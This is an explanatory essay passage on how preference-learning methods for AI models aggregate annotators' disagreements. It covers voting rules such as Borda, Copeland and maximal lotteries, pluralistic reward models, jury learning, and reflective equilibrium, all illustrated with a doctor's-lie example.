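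| Reply | Preferred to A (per cent) | Preferred to B (per cent) | Preferred to C (per cent) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the lie was wrong | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B: it depends | 40 | – | 90 | 65 |
| C: the lie was permissible | 40 | 10 | – | 25 |

Reply A is the first choice of 60 per cent and beats each of the others head to head, but reply B gets the highest score because it does so well against C. Replies with a higher average observed chance of winning must get higher scores. This is because, when the formula best fits the data, each reply's average predicted chance of winning equals its average observed chance, and raising a reply's score always raises its predicted average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

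A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select it among the known defects of Borda-like rules. One argument for the Borda winner, reply B, is that nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the rule favours broad acceptability over the strong support of a narrower group, and its critics complain that it favours bland answers.

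Small decisions about how to prepare the data can change the winner. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers replace the individual answers to each comparison with the majority's answer before fitting the scores. This turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Reply A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the system now favours A instead of B.

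Rewording can do the same. Suppose the engineer adds two paraphrases of reply B, and people are evenly divided between the three versions. Each version now averages (40 + 50 + 50 + 90)/4, or 57.5 per cent, while A still averages 60. Reply A wins, although nobody has changed her mind about the doctor. Language models produce many paraphrases, so Halpern and colleagues regard this as a natural problem for them. They describe one solution, which gives less weight to replies that have many close neighbours. This requires a definition of closeness, and two replies that differ only by the word "not" should presumably not count as close.

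The theorem assumes that the engineer has unlimited data and can set each option's score independently. In practice one network scores everything, so changing one score changes others. In a 2024 paper that Halpern and colleagues discuss, Luise Ge and her co-authors proved that, of two replies, a model with this kind of restriction can give the lower score to the one every annotator prefers.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care, so a group that mildly prefers one reply and a group that desperately needs it can produce identical data. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so it learns to mention them less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but a few students never find out how they could afford college.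 The researchers proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank options by their average benefit, however many comparisons it has.

### Models that preserve the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the model output a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that hidden context may matter. They tested this on chatbot data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each annotator had used. The model's features explained 53 per cent of the variation in its scores on the combined data, against 89 and 77 per cent on the two halves separately, so the method detected that context was missing.

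They then ranked replies by the bottom of the range, which penalises any reply that some annotators would probably score badly. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary model rated the harmful reply higher in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for the best version of the cautious method. The cautious method was 66 per cent accurate in judging helpfulness, and the ordinary model 68 per cent. The benefit came from the caution, since the same model without it rated the harmful reply higher in 32 per cent of cases.

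Caution makes sense when the low scores come from people who have spotted a danger. But in the case of the doctor's lie, it would penalise both the reply that condemns him and the reply that excuses him, and favour the least committal one. A range of scores also doesn't show who disagrees or why.

In 2025 Halpern, Micha, Ariel Procaccia and Itai Shapira proposed fitting several scoring models whose combined choices match the split in people's preferences. If 60 per cent of people prefer one reply, models with 60 per cent of the total weight should prefer it too. Each model has a consistent outlook, and nobody has to sort the annotators into groups beforehand. The developer must still decide what a user sees. Halpern and colleagues' options include showing a selection of replies, drafting a consensus statement, matching the user's own preferences and picking a model at random. Each has a drawback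 for moral questions. For example, Halpern and colleagues warn that matching the user's views may entrench them. Picking a model at random could give opposite verdicts to two people who ask about the same lie.

Mitchell Gordon and colleagues' *Jury Learning* (2022) lets the person who builds the system choose the voters. It predicts how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item. The builder decides which groups should sit on an imaginary jury and in what proportions. The software then fills the seats with simulated annotators and combines their predicted votes. A jury on abusive comments might include more people from groups that often receive them. When practitioners composed juries, 14 per cent of the results differed from the usual labels.

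Simulating a jury makes explicit the choice of whose judgements to count, which is not visible in a majority label. Coyne cites it as a clear example of treating annotators as authorities. But the model only predicts what annotators would say, and simulated jurors cannot ask questions or change their minds after hearing one another. The predictions are presumably worst for small groups with few labels, which are often the groups a builder wants to include. Somebody also has to choose the jury, and two builders with different moral views can each choose one that agrees with them.

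### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tested how well a single scoring model for all annotators predicts the choices of those who are outnumbered. They simulated two groups with conflicting preferences. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 70 per cent of one group's choices. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, it correctly predicted 42 per cent, which is worse than chance.

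One alternative to using a single scoring model is to sort annotators into groups by the choices they make and fit a separate scoring model to each group. The language model is then trained to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off. On one dataset, this system's replies beat the original model's 57.5 per cent of the time by one group's standards and 60 per cent by the other's. Replies from a system trained with a single scoring model won 55 per cent of the time by the first group's standards and 45 per cent by the second's when the data were skewed ten to one.

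That comparison favours the new method, whose training groups were balanced. With balanced data, the single model's figures are 56 and 52 per cent, which make a fairer comparison. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 served as both the annotators and the judge. The groups' wishes may also have been easier to reconcile than moral verdicts. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted cheerful film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But a reply that told one person the lie was wrong and another that it was not would contradict itself.

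The principle of helping the worst-off group also gives a tiny group as much influence as a huge one. If the software grouped together five annotators who thought doctors should lie whenever it was convenient, their dissatisfaction would count as much as that of the other 95. A developer therefore has to decide which groups have a claim to protection before using the method, because the software's sorting cannot determine this.

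The way the data are collected can also obscure disagreement. If each annotator makes only one comparison, a population that has no preference looks the same as one split evenly between two camps with strong opposing preferences, because each reply wins half the time in both. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell such populations apart. Collecting the second comparison takes little extra effort, but it helps only if the company keeps each person's answers together.

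### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose a voting rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. In one version of their proposal, several people rank the same replies, and developers merge the rankings with an explicit rule before training a model on the result. To show how much the rule can matter, they give an example in which 23 people rank three options. Four people rank them X, Y, Z; four X, Z, Y; nine Y, Z, X; four Z, X, Y; and two Z, Y, X.

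| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second | Z, with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20 |
| Instant run-off | Drop the option with the fewest first places, then compare the rest | X, by 12 to 11 |
| Ranked pairs | Ignore the narrowest majority that keeps the group's preferences going in a circle | Y |

Here a majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X, though every individual is consistent. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that one person's preferences must determine the result if a rule for ranking three or more options meets three conditions: it always produces a consistent ranking, it follows unanimous preferences, and it ranks any two options only by how people compare those two. Most practical rules violate the third condition, so the ranking of two replies can depend on a third reply, as the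 ranking of A and B depended on C.

Another way out of the circle is to choose at random. A *maximal lottery* sets the odds so that, on average, no other option or mixture of options beats it in a majority comparison. In this example X beats Y by 1 vote, Y beats Z by 3 and Z beats X by 7, so the odds are 3 in 11 for X, 7 in 11 for Y and 1 in 11 for Z. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model towards this kind of lottery without first scoring each reply. When people's choices closely follow their preferences, the worst-case loss of average satisfaction under Nash learning is at most about half that of ordinary preference learning, and no rule using the same anonymous comparisons can guarantee a smaller loss. But if one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. Reply A would therefore win every time, and the 40 people who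 rank it last would gain nothing from the randomness.

People may also misreport their views to influence the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three annotators who would honestly rate a reply 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the first gives it 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 she wants. The median is 6 either way. A company that uses medians therefore gets more honest ratings, but it ignores how strongly the first annotator objects.

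*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of learning from preferences contains some rule for collective decisions, even if its designers didn't intend one. That is a good reason to choose the rule openly. Developers can use social choice theory to work out which conditions a rule satisfies, but whether a compromise should beat a majority's first choice is a moral and political question.

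### Revising principles instead of counting votes

All these methods take people's answers as given, but in public reflective equilibrium, philosophers or officials apply Rawls's method to the public's judgements, so both the principles and the judgements can change. An early example is Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit's book *Disadvantage* (2007). They took the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of what people need to live well and discussed it with people who used or provided social services in Israel and England. They then added entries such as being able to live within the law and speak the local language.

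Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed a version of reflective equilibrium for policy in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* (2021), with the Moral Machine as their case study. They argue that the survey's results should inform the rules for self-driving cars without dictating them, as part of a deliberation that looks for coherence between public attitudes, people's behaviour and competing ethical principles. If many respondents would rather a car hit a homeless person than an executive, for instance, planners could set that preference aside because it conflicts with much better supported principles of equality. Savulescu and his colleagues would give public attitudes more influence where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists largely agree.

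To apply this method to the doctor's lie, the company would first ask the 60 and the 40 for their reasons. Perhaps most of the 40 assumed that the patient did not want to know. The company could then change "doctors must not lie to patients" to "doctors must not lie to patients who want the truth" and ask the annotators to judge the case again, both with a patient who wants the truth and with one who does not. If the split nearly disappears, the original 60–40 result came mostly from an ambiguity in the story, which no voting rule could have revealed. If the split remains, the company at least knows that the annotators disagree about lying rather than about what the patient wanted.

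The method gives a lot of power to whoever runs it. If planners may set aside judgements that conflict with good principles, they can set aside the ones they dislike, and deciding which questions ethicists largely agree about is partly a moral judgement too. In *Reflective Equilibrium* (2017), Alice Baderin asks whether the equilibrium should be an individual's or the public's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, principles and theories influence an equilibrium only if the person deliberating is persuaded by them. In the public version, that person might be the philosopher, who treats the public's views as suggestions, or it might be the public, who would have to hear the arguments and find them convincing, which few surveys give people the chance to do.

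A public may also have no coherent view to bring into equilibrium. Suppose a third of the annotators condemn the doctor because they think the patient wanted the truth and that lying to such a patient is wrong. Another third agree that he wanted the truth but excuse the doctor because they think the lie was a kindness. The rest think it wrong to lie to patients who want the truth, but excuse the doctor because they believe this patient did not. Two-thirds of the annotators therefore accept each premise needed to condemn the doctor, yet two-thirds excuse him. Every annotator is consistent, so asking them to reflect further may change nothing, and the company has to decide whether to follow the majority on the premises or on the verdict.
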